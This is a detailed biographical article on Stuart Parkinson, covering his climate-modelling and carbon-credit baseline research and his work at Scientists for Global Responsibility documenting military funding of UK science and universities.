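# Stuart Parkinson: from physics and climate research to Scientists for Global Responsibility

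## Who is Stuart Parkinson, and how did he come to lead Scientists for Global Responsibility?

Stuart Parkinson is a British environmental scientist and campaigner who has been executive director of Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) since 2003. SGR is a UK membership organisation of scientists, engineers and others that researches and campaigns on the ethical use of science and technology. Parkinson trained in physics and electronic engineering, then took a doctorate in climate modelling. Much of his later work examines what share of research money the armed forces and the arms industry receive, how much greenhouse gas they emit and how they use artificial intelligence.

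Parkinson worked on military engineering projects as a student, and he has spent most of his career since arguing that such projects take too much of Britain's science funding and talent. Nearly all the public information about his early years comes from SGR, which in practice means Parkinson or his colleagues.

### From military engineering to climate science

Parkinson's first degree was a BEng in physics and electronic engineering. According to SGR's *Staff and Directors* page, he worked on military engineering projects during an industrial placement, an experience that "caused him to question the ethics of his career path". He finished the degree and then enrolled at Lancaster University for a PhD on the mathematical modelling of global climate change. SGR does not name the university where he took his first degree or the placement employer, and it gives no dates for these steps.

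*Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2005), an SGR report on military involvement in British science that Parkinson co-edited, gives a slightly different account. According to its notes on contributors, he "started his career as an electronic engineer working for a military corporation", and ethical concerns then led him to return to university for the PhD. That wording suggests he gave up a job in the arms industry after graduating, whereas the later biography describes him turning away from the field while still a student. Both may refer to the same months, since a student on a placement does work for a company.

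The placement version is more specific, and it fits a January 2014 blog post, *Interview with Dr Stuart Parkinson, head of scientists for global responsibility* (2014), whose writer traces Parkinson's political understanding to military projects he worked on while studying for his degree. The blogger presumably got this from Parkinson or SGR, so the post is weak independent confirmation. None of the three accounts gives details of the projects or of what troubled him about them.

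After his doctorate, Parkinson took a postdoctoral post at the University of Surrey's Centre for Environmental Strategy, where he worked mainly on climate and energy policy. SGR adds that, while at Surrey, he advised the British negotiators at the UN climate talks and served as an expert reviewer for the United Nations body that assesses climate research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An expert reviewer comments on drafts of the panel's reports but does not write them.

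He then spent a year at the environmental campaign group Friends of the Earth, co-ordinating research and policy work on the link between environmental problems and social injustice. SGR's staff page is the only source for that year. The 2005 note lists "environmental inequality" among his fields of work, which is consistent with the staff page, but it does not name Friends of the Earth.

### What SGR is

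In 1992, three British groups merged to form SGR: Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, Electronics and Computing for Peace, and Psychologists for Peace. Members of the recently dissolved British Society for Social Responsibility in Science also joined, according to a thirty-year timeline that Parkinson compiled (SGR, 2022). Architects and Engineers for Social Responsibility merged with SGR in 2005.

The first chair was Philip Webber, who began his career as a research physicist at Imperial College London. Webber co-wrote two books on nuclear weapons, *London After the Bomb* and *Crisis over Cruise*, helped to organise the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal of 1983, and later ran a large environmental programme for Kirklees Council in West Yorkshire. He has chaired SGR since 1992, except in 2001–3, and now shares the role with Jan Maskell, an occupational psychologist. SGR's leadership has been unusually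 stable, as Parkinson has also been its director since 2003.

Opposition to nuclear weapons united SGR's founders, but the agenda soon widened. SGR helped to stage four "Science for the Earth" conferences between 1992 and 1996, and in 1998 it took up genetic engineering. Its main activity in 1997 and 1998 was the Climate Train, a journey by thirty-six scientists and environmentalists from Europe to the UN climate conference in Kyoto. They travelled by train, boat and bicycle, meeting local scientists in Moscow, Novosibirsk and Beijing. SGR estimates in *The Climate Train* that travelling this way has about an eighth of the warming effect of flying. One of the travellers, Michelle Valentine, addressed the main assembly in Kyoto and called for changes in Western lifestyles.

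The current list of concerns has four headings, which appear in Medact's *Scientists for Global Responsibility*, a page that the health charity Medact carries in SGR's own words:

- security and disarmament
- climate change and energy, including nuclear power
- the question of who controls science and technology
- emerging technologies

Much of what distinguishes SGR falls under the third heading. Many groups oppose nuclear weapons or campaign on climate change, but SGR also asks who pays for research and how the money affects which subjects scientists study and how candid they are.

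SGR is a small organisation. Its statement *Dr David Kelly*, on the death of a government weapons expert in July 2003, described it as an organisation of approximately 600 scientists. Ten years later, SGR (2013) put the membership at about 1,000, including social scientists, engineers, IT professionals and architects. The merger with the architects' and engineers' group probably accounts for part of the rise. Medact's undated page gives the membership only as "hundreds". All these figures are SGR's own. People without a scientific background can join as associate members. For the research behind *Soldiers in the Laboratory*, SGR drew on its members' money and on grants from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, the Network for Social Change, the Martin Ryle Trust and an international network of engineers and scientists to which it is affiliated.

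### From volunteer to director

According to SGR, Parkinson became its executive director in 2003 after five years as a volunteer on its National Co-ordinating Committee, the elected group that then ran the organisation. He would therefore have joined the committee in about 1998. During that period he also co-edited the first of SGR's booklets on ethical careers for young scientists.

Parkinson also chaired SGR, though his current biography doesn't mention it. The author's note in *Career choice and climate change* (Parkinson, 2003) describes him as "Chair of Scientists for Global Responsibility", and the publication list in SGR's *Ethical careers in science and technology* dates that briefing to March 2003. This was during the break in Webber's tenure, so Parkinson very likely served as chair for some or all of that break, although the month he took over is not on record. By the annual general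 meeting in September 2003, Webber was back as acting chair and Parkinson was a paid employee of SGR.

In the 2022 timeline, Parkinson describes the job as a "newly created staff post to oversee expansion of organisation". The expansion was modest. According to the report of the 2003 general meeting, printed in the November issue of SGR's newsletter (SGR, 2003), the executive director and a researcher, Chris Langley, each worked half-time, and the administrator's hours had just gone up from 40 to 50 per cent of a full week. Together the three posts came to one and a half full-time jobs. The meeting also heard that SGR needed more members to build on its recent growth.

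### What he set out to do

Parkinson opened his column in the same newsletter, "A few words from the Director", with David Kelly, the Ministry of Defence biological weapons expert who had died in July 2003 after being caught up in a dispute between the government and the BBC. The dispute was over whether ministers had exaggerated the threat in a government dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Parkinson thought the evidence given to Lord Hutton's official inquiry proved that they had, to justify a decision already taken to go to war. He wrote this before Hutton had published any findings.

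He then compared it with a second case, involving a government panel that was reviewing the science of genetically modified (GM) crops. One member, Carlo Leifert of Newcastle University, had resigned because he felt that industry bias on the panel kept gaps in the evidence for GM farming from getting proper attention. Another, Andrew Stirling of Sussex University, had received a private warning that his research funding would be at risk if he remained sceptical. Parkinson called the parallels between the two cases "disturbing". In his view, scientists in both had come under strong pressure because their reading of the evidence did not suit powerful political or commercial interests, and he thought it was the job of groups such as SGR to challenge those interests.

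The two cases were less alike than he suggested. Kelly's involved secret intelligence and a dispute over sources, while the GM case involved the make-up of an advisory panel and one alleged threat to a grant. But the comparison shows how the new director meant to connect SGR's scattered interests. He could treat weapons, crops and climate as instances of one problem, the power of governments and companies over what scientists study and feel free to say.

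Parkinson wrote three more reports for the issue, including one on the careers booklets. In his report on climate change, he criticised press coverage of the record heat of August 2003, which had caused an estimated 11,000 or more extra deaths in France. He wrote that newspapers and broadcasters could have examined how climate disasters harm poor countries most, the theme of his year at Friends of the Earth, but many had instead staged a debate on whether the Sun was to blame for global warming. He did not want to shut down the scientific debate, but he thought a handful of dissenters had received far more coverage than their case deserved. He added SGR's name to a letter of protest to the main British media and urged members to write too.

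The report on science policy was closer to the work that later occupied him most. The Ministry of Defence's research and development budget had risen to £2.6 billion in 2002/03, up 23 per cent in real terms in one year. SGR condemned the rise in a press release and asked for more money to go to areas such as cleaner technologies. Parkinson acknowledged that the increase only brought the budget back to its 1990s average, which makes it look less like a new build-up. Langley had begun a study of military influence on science that July, and Parkinson cited the budget as a reason the study was timely.

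The rest of the column covered routine business for a group that needed more members. SGR had enclosed copies of a new recruitment leaflet, which it asked members to pass to colleagues or pin to a noticeboard at work, and a questionnaire on what they wanted from the group. Over a few months, the director had also lectured to Foreign Office staff on the science and politics of climate change, addressed the Women's Engineering Society and taken part in a public meeting on GM crops in Lancaster.

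### The post since 2003

SGR's staff has grown slowly. In 2013 it advertised for an office manager to support Parkinson, working 15 hours a week. A year later it moved its office from Kent to an eco-village near Lancaster, and in 2020 it moved into the city. Andrew Simms, a writer on economics and the environment who had been policy director of the New Economics Foundation, had joined as assistant director by 2018. The 2022 timeline puts the staff at seven.

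SGR's more recent *Contact Us* page lists five staff: Parkinson, Simms, a finance and membership manager, a communications assistant and a campaigner on the militarisation of science education. Maskell also runs education projects as a consultant. All the staff work part-time, so the headcount overstates SGR's size.

Parkinson is still executive director, and signed himself that way in November 2025. The job gives him a seat on SGR's six-member board, alongside the two co-chairs, two other volunteers and the finance manager, who is also on the staff. He also does a good deal of SGR's research. In a short biography, Medact calls him the co-ordinator of SGR's work on military influence on science and technology, and credits him with more than 15 years of research, writing and campaigning on the links between universities and military organisations.

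### The Nobel Peace Prize

SGR (2021) describes itself on the front of its journal as "Part of the campaign awarded the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize". This is accurate, but the prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition to which SGR belonged, and neither SGR nor Parkinson is a Nobel laureate.

ICAN had campaigned for the UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments agreed in 2017. SGR contributed mainly research, which is credited to Webber. In 2013 he wrote a briefing that used new climate modelling to estimate whether firing Britain's nuclear weapons could cause a "nuclear winter", a severe cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. SGR reports that ICAN used the briefing to argue for the treaty, and that Webber was an expert witness at the conferences that led up to it. Neither claim is evidence of how much SGR's work influenced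 any government.

Parkinson has since taken up the same subject. In *Slides from CND Conference by Dr Stuart Parkinson* (2025), he circulated his talks on nuclear winter and the British military's carbon footprint. He had given them to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Glasgow and London, after a preview at a meeting of ICAN's British members.

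## What did his climate research find?

Parkinson completed his Lancaster doctorate in 1995. His thesis, *The application of stochastic modelling techniques to global climate change*, used stochastic techniques, which build chance into a calculation, to examine how far long-range climate calculations can be trusted. He and Peter Young, of Lancaster's centre for environmental systems and statistics, published the main results in *Uncertainty and sensitivity in global carbon cycle modelling* (1998). The Natural Environment Research Council, a public funder of British science, paid for the research through a studentship.

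The paper is about how much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stays in the air, which affects how much the planet warms. Researchers estimate this with a carbon-cycle model, a set of equations that tracks how carbon moves between air, ocean and land. In the 1990s they usually gave each quantity in such a model a single value and got a single curve for future carbon dioxide. Many of the quantities are poorly known, so a single curve doesn't show how uncertain the projection is. Parkinson and Young wanted to know how large that uncertainty was.

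### Running a model at random

They chose a well-known model that Ian Enting and Keith Lassey had described in 1993. It divides the world into 23 boxes: two for the atmosphere, two for life on land, one for the surface of the ocean and 18 for layers of deep water. Equations set the rate at which carbon passes from box to box. The flow from air to sea, for example, is

F = κ × (pₐ − pₛ)

where pₐ and pₛ are the pressures of carbon dioxide in the air and in the surface water, and κ is a parameter, a number that fixes how readily the gas crosses between them. The model starts in balance in 1765, and emissions from fossil fuels then upset the balance. It also tracks two rarer forms of carbon, carbon-13 and carbon-14. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s added a burst of carbon-14 to the atmosphere, and scientists have used its spread to check how fast carbon moves.

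Enting and Lassey had added several processes to an older model, and Parkinson and Young picked out the five they thought most speculative, including deforestation and the extra growth of plants in air rich in carbon dioxide. They switched each one on or off, which gave 32 versions of the model. All five made a significant difference to at least one result, so they could not discard any as unnecessary.

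Parkinson and Young next used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. They gave every parameter a bell curve, basing its centre and width on published measurements, other modelling work and expert opinion. For carbon dioxide before the industrial era, the curve centred on 275 parts per million (ppm), with a standard deviation of 15 ppm. Each run covered 1765 to 1990 and used a fresh value for each parameter. They calculated that 160 runs were enough to detect a shift of 4 ppm, a twentieth of the rise since 1765.

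Modellers normally tune parameters until the output fits past measurements. Parkinson and Young did not, because they wanted to test the model's structure, and tuning assumes the structure is right. In the version that fitted best, the average run gave 351 ppm in 1990, against a measured 353, but the 95 per cent range was ±43 ppm, about 20 times the uncertainty in the measurement. No version came close to the measured carbon-14. At Enting's request, they tried again with the values he and Lassey had found by tuning. The average then came much closer, but the spread remained very wide.

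To find out which parameters mattered, they sorted the runs into an acceptable group, whose results lay near the measurements, and an unacceptable group. If a parameter has no influence, its values should look much the same in both groups. A standard statistical test scores the difference from 0 to 1, and in this case a score above 0.161 counted as significant. Six of more than 20 parameters reached it:

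- the rate at which cosmic rays produce carbon-14 (0.325)
- the carbon-13 content of pre-industrial air (0.297)
- the pre-industrial size of the "old biosphere", the slower-changing store of carbon on land (0.295)
- the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide (0.226)
- net primary production, the carbon that plants take up in growing (0.214)
- the time carbon dioxide takes to pass between air and sea (0.191)

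The top two rank highest because the test required each run to match the rare forms of carbon as well as carbon dioxide. The other four are a better guide to where new measurements would improve a forecast. The result is still rough, because so few runs fell within the error limits of the measurements that Parkinson and Young had to make the limits five times wider.

### How much carbon dioxide in 2100?

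They then ran the best-fitting version forward under IS92a, an emissions scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and got 664 ± 144 ppm in 2100. They compared this result with three earlier studies of the same scenario. Schimel and colleagues, writing for the IPCC, had compared several models; Wigley and Raper had varied the feedbacks in one model; and Enting and Lassey had varied their own model's parameters within limits set by observations.

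| Calculation | Carbon dioxide in 2100 (ppm) | Width of range (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and Young, full uncertainties | 664 ± 144 | 288 |
| The same, with uncertainties halved | 658 ± 71 | 142 |
| The same, with the 1990 level fixed | 674 ± 84 | 168 |
| The same, with both changes | 669 ± 48 | 96 |
| Enting and Lassey | 615 to 683 | 68 |
| Wigley and Raper | 740 to 800 | 60 |
| Schimel and colleagues | 667 to 719 | 52 |

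The range of 288 ppm is the most striking figure and the easiest to criticise, because it includes runs that had already gone wrong by 1990, when the true level was known to within 2 ppm. Fixing the 1990 level removes those runs and narrows the range to 168 ppm. Halving the uncertainties as well narrows it to 96 ppm, but the factor of two was arbitrary, as the paper states. The fairest comparison is with Enting and Lassey, who used the same model and also studied its parameters. The new range is between 1.4 and 2.5 times as wide as their 68 ppm. This still supports the claim that earlier work had made the future look too predictable, though by much less than the 288 ppm figure suggests.

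Parkinson and Young worried most about their assumption that the parameters vary independently. Other researchers had suggested that some vary together, such as the rates at which gas enters the sea and mixes downwards. If so, random draws will produce combinations that never occur in nature, and the spread may be too wide. They had too little independent information to build these links into the model, so they tested the assumption on a much simpler imitation with only seven parameters. Ignoring the links there narrowed the spread to an average of 60 per cent of its width with the links included. Assuming independence therefore doesn't always exaggerate uncertainty, but they accepted that the full model might behave differently.

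They also cautioned that many parameter values came from laboratories or local field studies and might not hold for the whole planet, and that they had examined only three outputs, each at a single date. They called the study preliminary and asked for more work before anyone drew firmer conclusions.

Later researchers also approached the problem by comparing whole models. Huntingford, Lowe and colleagues (2009), in *Contributions of carbon cycle uncertainty to future climate projection spread*, took 11 climate models with a built-in carbon cycle and imitated each with a simple model. They then swapped the carbon-cycle settings between models, and separately the settings for how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. On average, differences in the carbon cycle produced about 40 per cent as much spread in projected warming as differences in the physical climate response. Given identical emissions,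 the 11 models projected between 694 and 943 ppm of carbon dioxide for the 2090s.

That range of 249 ppm is close to Parkinson and Young's widest, but partly by luck. The emissions scenario was different, and much of the disagreement was about how strongly warming weakens the uptake of carbon by land and sea, a feedback that does not appear in their account of the Enting-Lassey model. They were right that the ranges of the early 1990s were too narrow, but they could not have found this reason from their random draws.

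### The case for simpler models

Two companion papers extended the argument beyond one model. In *Simplicity out of complexity in environmental modelling*, Young, Parkinson and Lees (1996) accepted that large models are important in environmental research but wanted methods that account for how poorly scientists understand most natural systems. They combined Monte Carlo simulation with two other methods: a technique for reducing a large model to its few dominant patterns of behaviour, and models built from measurements with as few parameters as the data can support. They tried this approach on the carbon cycle and on the heating and ventilation of a greenhouse.

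The clearest result came from the carbon-cycle example, in which a linear model of four equations reproduced 99.99 per cent of the Enting-Lassey model's response to fossil-fuel emissions between 1840 and 1990. This shows agreement with another model, not with the atmosphere itself. Parkinson and Young pointed out in 1998 that if simple linear equations can account for the past, past data are a weak test of the larger model's non-linear parts, which may matter more as carbon dioxide rises. The same doubt applies to forecasts made with the small model.

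In *Uncertainty, complexity and concepts of good science in climate-change modeling* (1998), Shackley, Young, Parkinson and Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, examined the general circulation model. This three-dimensional simulation of the atmosphere and oceans had become the leading source of advice on future climate. Its position seemed to rest on two common beliefs: that the most detailed model gives the truest picture, and that governments need such a picture before they can decide. The researchers thought both beliefs could be challenged. They pointed to errors in the models and to the approximations used for processes too small to simulate, and offered the carbon-cycle work as an example of another approach.

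The rest of the paper was about politics. The authors thought that climate modelling and international climate policy had developed together, and that each had gained authority from the other. They feared this would leave too much to experts and keep political choices out of public debate.

The climate modellers Ann Henderson-Sellers and Kendal McGuffie disputed the paper in *Climatic Change*, the journal that had published it. Shackley, Young and Parkinson (1999) replied there in the seven-page *Response to A. Henderson-Sellers and K. McGuffie*, citing new work by Young and two Boston University researchers on how model output compares with observations. Researchers still debate the wider question. In *The need for pluralism in climate modelling*, Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024) asked how funders should divide money between higher resolution, machine learning and other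 approaches if the aim is better decisions.

Parkinson's work does not support the argument, often made by opponents of climate policy, that uncertainty is a reason to doubt that people are warming the planet. Even the bottom of his widest range, 520 ppm, is almost 50% above the 1990 level, and the top is as likely as the bottom. If anything, he found the uncertainty worrying. His London talk *Climate change* (Parkinson, 2008) had the subtitle "why it could be worse than the IPCC projections".

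### Joint implementation and the baseline problem

At the University of Surrey, Parkinson applied the same methods to climate policy. He worked with Tim Jackson, later a professor of sustainable development there, and Katie Begg, a research fellow. The European Commission was their main funder. They studied joint implementation, an arrangement in which one country earns credit for cutting emissions through a project in another. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 allowed it between industrialised countries, and a similar scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, covered projects in developing countries. Supporters argued that joint implementation would cut emissions wherever that cost least.

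Jackson, Begg and Parkinson (1998), in *Trading Spaces*, divided such schemes into closed and open ones. In a closed scheme both countries have emissions targets, so a host that sells too many credits must make up the shortfall at home. They still saw a danger that some eastern European countries, already below their targets because of industrial decline since 1990, could sell credits for cuts that had happened anyway, a trade known as "hot air". In an open scheme, such as the Clean Development Mechanism, the host has no target, and its national accounts will not expose a bad credit.

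Every credit depends on a baseline, the estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Nobody can observe those emissions once the project goes ahead. Both sides also gain from setting the baseline too high, because the investor gets more credits and the host attracts more investment.

In an invented example, a foreign investor replaces a town's old oil boiler with a wood-fired one that saves 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The partners assume the old boiler would have lasted another 20 years, so they claim 200,000 tonnes of credits. But the town would have bought a wood boiler itself after eight years, so the project saves only 80,000 tonnes, and the other 120,000 tonnes of credits are false. If the investor's country uses all 200,000 tonnes of credits to emit more at home, and the host country has no emissions target, the world ends up with 120,000 tonnes more carbon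 dioxide than it would have without the project.

To see how large such errors might be, the Surrey group and partners in several countries studied thirteen real projects, most of them heating plants in Estonia and the Czech Republic that burned wood or other biomass. In *Overall Issues for Accounting for the Emissions Reductions of JI Projects*, Begg, Parkinson and colleagues reported that the engineering was much easier than choosing the baseline plant and the date when someone would have replaced it. A typical district-heating boiler on heavy fuel oil emits 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and real boilers differed little from the standard figures.

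For a heating project at Valga in Estonia, Monte Carlo simulation gave a saving of 97,000 tonnes, plus or minus 112 per cent. The lower end is below zero, so the project may have saved nothing. Checking the plant's actual output every year would narrow the margin to 80 per cent, but even detailed study could not establish what the town would have done without the project. The savings that governments officially reported for five projects fell anywhere from the bottom to the top of the plausible range. Savings calculated from planning documents were up to 70 per cent too high, mostly because heat demand fell as the countries reorganised their energy sectors.

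In *Accounting for flexibility against uncertain baselines*, Parkinson, Begg and colleagues (2001) estimated the uncertainty from the baseline alone at about ±35 per cent for projects that reduce demand, ±45 per cent for heat supply, ±55 per cent for combined heat and power, and ±60 per cent for electricity supply. The ranking is less certain than the general size of the figures, because the thirteen projects listed include only one that reduced demand and one combined heat and power plant.

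### The safeguards

Since better research could not remove the uncertainty, the group looked for rules that would stop people from exploiting it. Begg and colleagues gave an example of a package:

- An independent body, and not the investor, sets a cautious standard baseline for each type of project.
- The baseline starts from the old plant and, after about ten years, switches to the average for that sector.
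- Credits depend on the plant's measured output each year.
- At least one inspection confirms how the plant is running.

Changes to the baseline would apply only to future credits, so investors would keep those they already held. A simpler option was to stop all credits after about ten years, though this would deter investors in long-lived projects. The package would limit false credits but not eliminate them, and a cautious baseline would give some good projects fewer credits than they deserved.

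Parkinson (2000) explained these ideas to SGR's members in a newsletter article, *The Clean Development Mechanism*. He wrote that environmentalists were "not entirely" right to dismiss the savings as unreal. He thought the mechanism could help or harm the climate, depending on rules that governments had yet to agree. He wanted developing countries to choose the projects, and he wanted credits to be limited for forestry and excluded for nuclear power. He also rejected the economists' hope that computer models of a country's energy system would produce reliable baselines. He had good general reasons, such as the difficulty of predicting fuel prices, but the group's direct test had covered only two wind farms.

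He also raised a less familiar problem, which *JI/CDM crediting under the Kyoto Protocol* (Parkinson 1999) had already examined. Countries could collect credits from 2000 and count them towards their targets for 2008 to 2012, but faced no penalty for doing nothing in the meantime. He cited an estimate that this would weaken the American target from a 7 per cent cut to a 5 per cent cut. He proposed partial crediting, which grants credit for only a fraction of each saving.

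### The book and the official roles

SGR describes Parkinson as "co-author of a book on the Kyoto Protocol". The book is *Flexibility in climate policy* (Jackson, Begg and Parkinson, 2001). Its library record lists the three as editors, but they also wrote much of it. "Co-author" is a loose but fair description of Parkinson, because his name is on at least five of the ten chapters and he is the lead author of the chapters on counting emissions savings and on uncertainty.

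SGR is the only source for his roles as IPCC reviewer and adviser to the British negotiators, though both are plausible given his publications. The closest independent evidence is *Issues for the Clean Development Mechanism* (Begg, Anderson and colleagues, 1999), a working paper that Parkinson co-wrote under a contract with the Department for International Development, then Britain's aid ministry. The British government was paying his group for research on the Kyoto mechanisms, but the contract is not evidence that he advised its negotiators.

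## What has he edited and written about science and the military?

By the time the Kyoto book came out in 2001, Parkinson was also editing careers advice for SGR. That summer he and Vanessa Spedding, who later co-wrote SGR's briefing on the Iraq war, published a 32-page introduction to ethical careers in science and technology, according to SGR's *Publications* page. Ten short briefings on single subjects had followed by 2006. Corporate Watch's *Scientists for Global Responsibility launch new ethical careers briefing* (January 2003) lists the first four, on climate change, cleaner technologies, animal experiments and sustainable development.

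### Careers advice and a journal

The briefings asked young scientists to consider how their work would affect other people and the environment. Chris Langley applied this to military work in *Scientists or soldiers?* (2006), which covered its ethics and the alternatives to it. He had already set out the choice in the 2005 report *Soldiers in the Laboratory*. Langley advised scientists to find out whether the military had an interest in their field, and then to judge whether the work favoured the use of force or helped to tackle the causes of conflict. They could stay and press their funders to think more broadly about security, or take a civilian job, as Parkinson had done.

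SGR estimates that it distributed about 50,000 copies over 15 years, up from just over 5,000 at the time of the 2003 notice. There is no sign that anyone checked whether the advice changed readers' careers.

Parkinson also wrote regularly for the SGR Newsletter, which ran to nearly 50 issues between 1992 and 2018. Issues averaged 24 pages of feature articles, reviews and SGR news, according to the *SGR Newsletters* page. In 2019 SGR replaced the newsletter with an annual journal, *Responsible Science*, edited by Andrew Simms and Parkinson.

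The second issue of *Responsible Science* (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2020) is mostly about climate change, with articles by academics such as Lorraine Whitmarsh and Rebecca Willis and an interview with the climate scientist Kevin Anderson. It also covers the war in Yemen, nuclear arms control, pension funds and gas made from organic matter. Simms reports a survey in which 87 per cent of the scientists who replied had considered what climate targets meant for their own lives, but only 52 per cent thought they lived accordingly. *Responsible Science* is closer to a campaigning magazine than to an academic journal. Its articles often cite research, but they appear beside SGR's news and an invitation to join, and both editors contribute articles.

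### Following the money

Langley wrote *Soldiers in the Laboratory*, and Parkinson and Webber edited it. In a later talk, Langley called it the first broad study of the subject in Britain and explained that he had worked mainly from published literature, with some interviews and material from the web. SGR gave these main figures in the summary:

- The Ministry of Defence spent £2.6 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2003/04, 30 per cent of all public R&D money.
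- It employed 40 per cent of the government's R&D staff.
- It spent only about 6 per cent of its whole budget on preventing conflict.

Langley also described new partnerships between the ministry, arms companies and universities, and complained of secrecy that often had nothing to do with national security. He recommended moving a third to a half of the military R&D budget to peacebuilding, environmental problems and poverty. At the 2003/04 level, that would have been roughly £0.9 billion to £1.3 billion a year. He offered the share as a first estimate and wanted a public review to settle the amount. Langley, Parkinson and Webber wrote two follow-up reports, in 2007 and 2008, the second about universities.

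Parkinson was the first-named author of *Offensive Insecurity* (2013), written with Barnaby Pace and Webber. They obtained data on the ministry's R&D programmes through Freedom of Information requests, an advance on the 2005 report, which had relied mostly on published material. Parkinson wrote in SGR's timeline that the data exposed an "aggressive agenda", and he made the same charge in *The Guardian* when the report came out. Spending data cannot settle whether the agenda was aggressive, because a government can use the same submarine or combat aircraft to attack a country or to deter an attack. Parkinson and his co-authors added a supplement on nuclear weapons R&D in February 2014.

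The next large study, *Irresponsible Science?* (Parkinson and Wood, 2019), covered the professions rather than government. It examined 20 British professional bodies, including the Royal Society and the Institute of Physics, for financial links with fossil-fuel and arms companies. Parkinson and Philip Wood, a researcher whose post at SGR came through a Quaker scheme for peace workers, used annual reports, accounts and websites, and graded each type of link on a scale that ran up to "very high".

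Parkinson and Wood found the closest links in school education. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, had for years been the only lead sponsor of the Big Bang science fair, whose main organiser is EngineeringUK. Almost all the Royal Academy of Engineering's downloadable teaching materials involved arms companies, the armed forces or military technology. Shell had given EngineeringUK at least £1 million for another schools programme. Parkinson and Wood wanted professional bodies to end such branding and to publish every corporate payment above £1,000 for school programmes and events. SGR has a stake in this because it runs a science week for schools as an alternative to the Big Bang fair.

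Parkinson and Wood learned much less about investments. Fifteen of the bodies held investments, but the pair could trace only about 5 per cent of the assets and could not tell whether any body had invested heavily in arms. This is good evidence of poor disclosure, but it does not show how much the bodies held in arms company shares.

This report had more visible effects than most of SGR's work. Bill McGuire, a climate scientist and SGR patron, resigned from the Geological Society after 40 years over its fossil-fuel links, though according to SGR the findings confirmed a decision he had already made. Writing in the journal, SGR campaigner Liz Kalaugher (2022) reported that more than half of the 20 bodies now had some kind of responsible investment policy and that three no longer invested in arms. Climate campaigners were pressing many institutions to divest in those years, so SGR can claim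 only part of the credit.

### What the military spends now

In his talk *The military influence on UK science and technology*, given to a seminar on militarism in universities, Parkinson (2023) put government spending on military R&D at £1.8 billion in 2021, or 13 per cent of all government R&D. Langley's figure for 2003/04 was 30 per cent. Parkinson pointed out that the comparison is rough because official statisticians changed their methods for the years from 2019. But the fall began earlier, and in 2012 he wrote a newsletter article called "The decline of UK military R&D". His warnings about growing military influence therefore concern a recent rise that followed a long fall.

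In the 2021 figures, military R&D spending rose by £768 million and civilian R&D spending fell by £748 million, including £331 million from research for overseas development. Parkinson concluded that the government was taking money directly from civilian science to fund the military. The two sums are close, but that alone does not prove a transfer, and the government was cutting overseas aid as a whole at the time.

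Another of his figures looks wrong. The slides list £6.6 billion of "extra" military R&D for 2021 to 2025, but a year earlier, in *Militarising research*, Parkinson (2022) had described the same £6.6 billion as the total for four years. The earlier description is almost certainly right, because £6.6 billion over four years averages £1.65 billion a year, close to the government's entire military R&D spending in 2021.

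He also calculated that the government spent 16 times as much on military R&D as on renewable energy R&D. This ratio compares all military research with one branch of energy research, and he acknowledged that industry pays for much of the work on renewables.

Military money reaches universities through the ministry's laboratories, foreign governments, arms companies and schemes run jointly with civilian research councils. Parkinson estimated the total at hundreds of millions of pounds a year but called the figures "very uncertain". He accepted that this was a small part of universities' income but thought it still mattered, because it goes mainly to engineering, computing and physics, gives the arms industry a steady supply of recruits and discourages ethical questions. He asked whether universities should refuse military funding unless a project meets set tests of public benefit. SGR takes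 no military money.

Two years later, Laura Shewan (2025), SGR's campaigner on the militarisation of science education, argued in *Disciplining dissent* that a shortage of money was driving universities towards the arms industry. She also described how universities treated students who objected. Drawing on press reports, she wrote that Glasgow, Loughborough and Heriot-Watt had agreed to monitor student societies' social media for signs of protest, and that Cardiff had moved a careers fair online at BAE's request. She also reported that King's College, Cambridge, had promised to withdraw £2.2 million from arms companies by the end of 2025, a success for campaigners. Her claim that arms funding breaches universities' duty to benefit the public is less convincing, because she gives no legal argument for it.

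Government policy has since moved further from SGR's position. In October 2025 ministers committed £182 million to training people for the defence industry, and they later set up a Defence Universities Alliance to encourage students into it, according to a hostile account in Labour Outlook's *Books not Bombs* (2026). Many university managers welcome the money. A dean at the University of Plymouth called the opportunity "huge" in Times Higher Education's *Will defence research throw a lifeline to UK universities?*

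### The argument and the case for rearming

SGR's argument has changed little since 2005:

1. The armed forces and arms companies fund the subjects that are useful to them, and so steer what scientists study.
2. They look for security in superior weapons, so the causes of conflict, such as poverty and climate change, get far less research.
3. They employ skilled people whom civilian projects need.
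4. The government should therefore move public money from military R&D to areas such as renewable energy.

SGR has documented military funding of science much better than its effects. In *Militarising research*, Parkinson listed seven "technology families" that the Ministry of Defence wanted to exploit, from advanced materials to quantum computing. He thought the list showed that the ministry intended to bring most of British science within its influence. It does show wide ambitions, but not how many researchers changed their plans as a result. To find that out, SGR would need to compare similar departments with and without military funding, or ask scientists what they would otherwise have studied. The argument also assumes that a government would spend any money saved on military research on civilian science, when it could spend it on hospitals or tax cuts.

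SGR's opponents seem to have published little criticism of its figures. They have mostly defended military research in general. For example, *Securonomics* (2025), by the British think tank the Council on Geostrategy, urges Britain to build up its scientific and industrial capacity to deter its adversaries. King's College London's *Benefit not a burden* argues that a country that depends on foreign suppliers may lose its freedom to act in a crisis.

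Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made both points more urgent. An advocate quoted in Times Higher Education's *Defence work a 'fundamental responsibility' of universities* cited Russia's conventional forces as well as its cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation.

Parkinson published *Militarising research* within weeks of the invasion. He argued that more weapons research would feed arms races, especially in nuclear and robotic technology, and draw money and expertise away from tackling poverty and climate change. He wanted more scientists to refuse military-funded work. In the 2023 talk he said that Britain had the world's sixth-largest military budget, and he wanted campaigners to challenge the idea that its forces were small or poorly armed.

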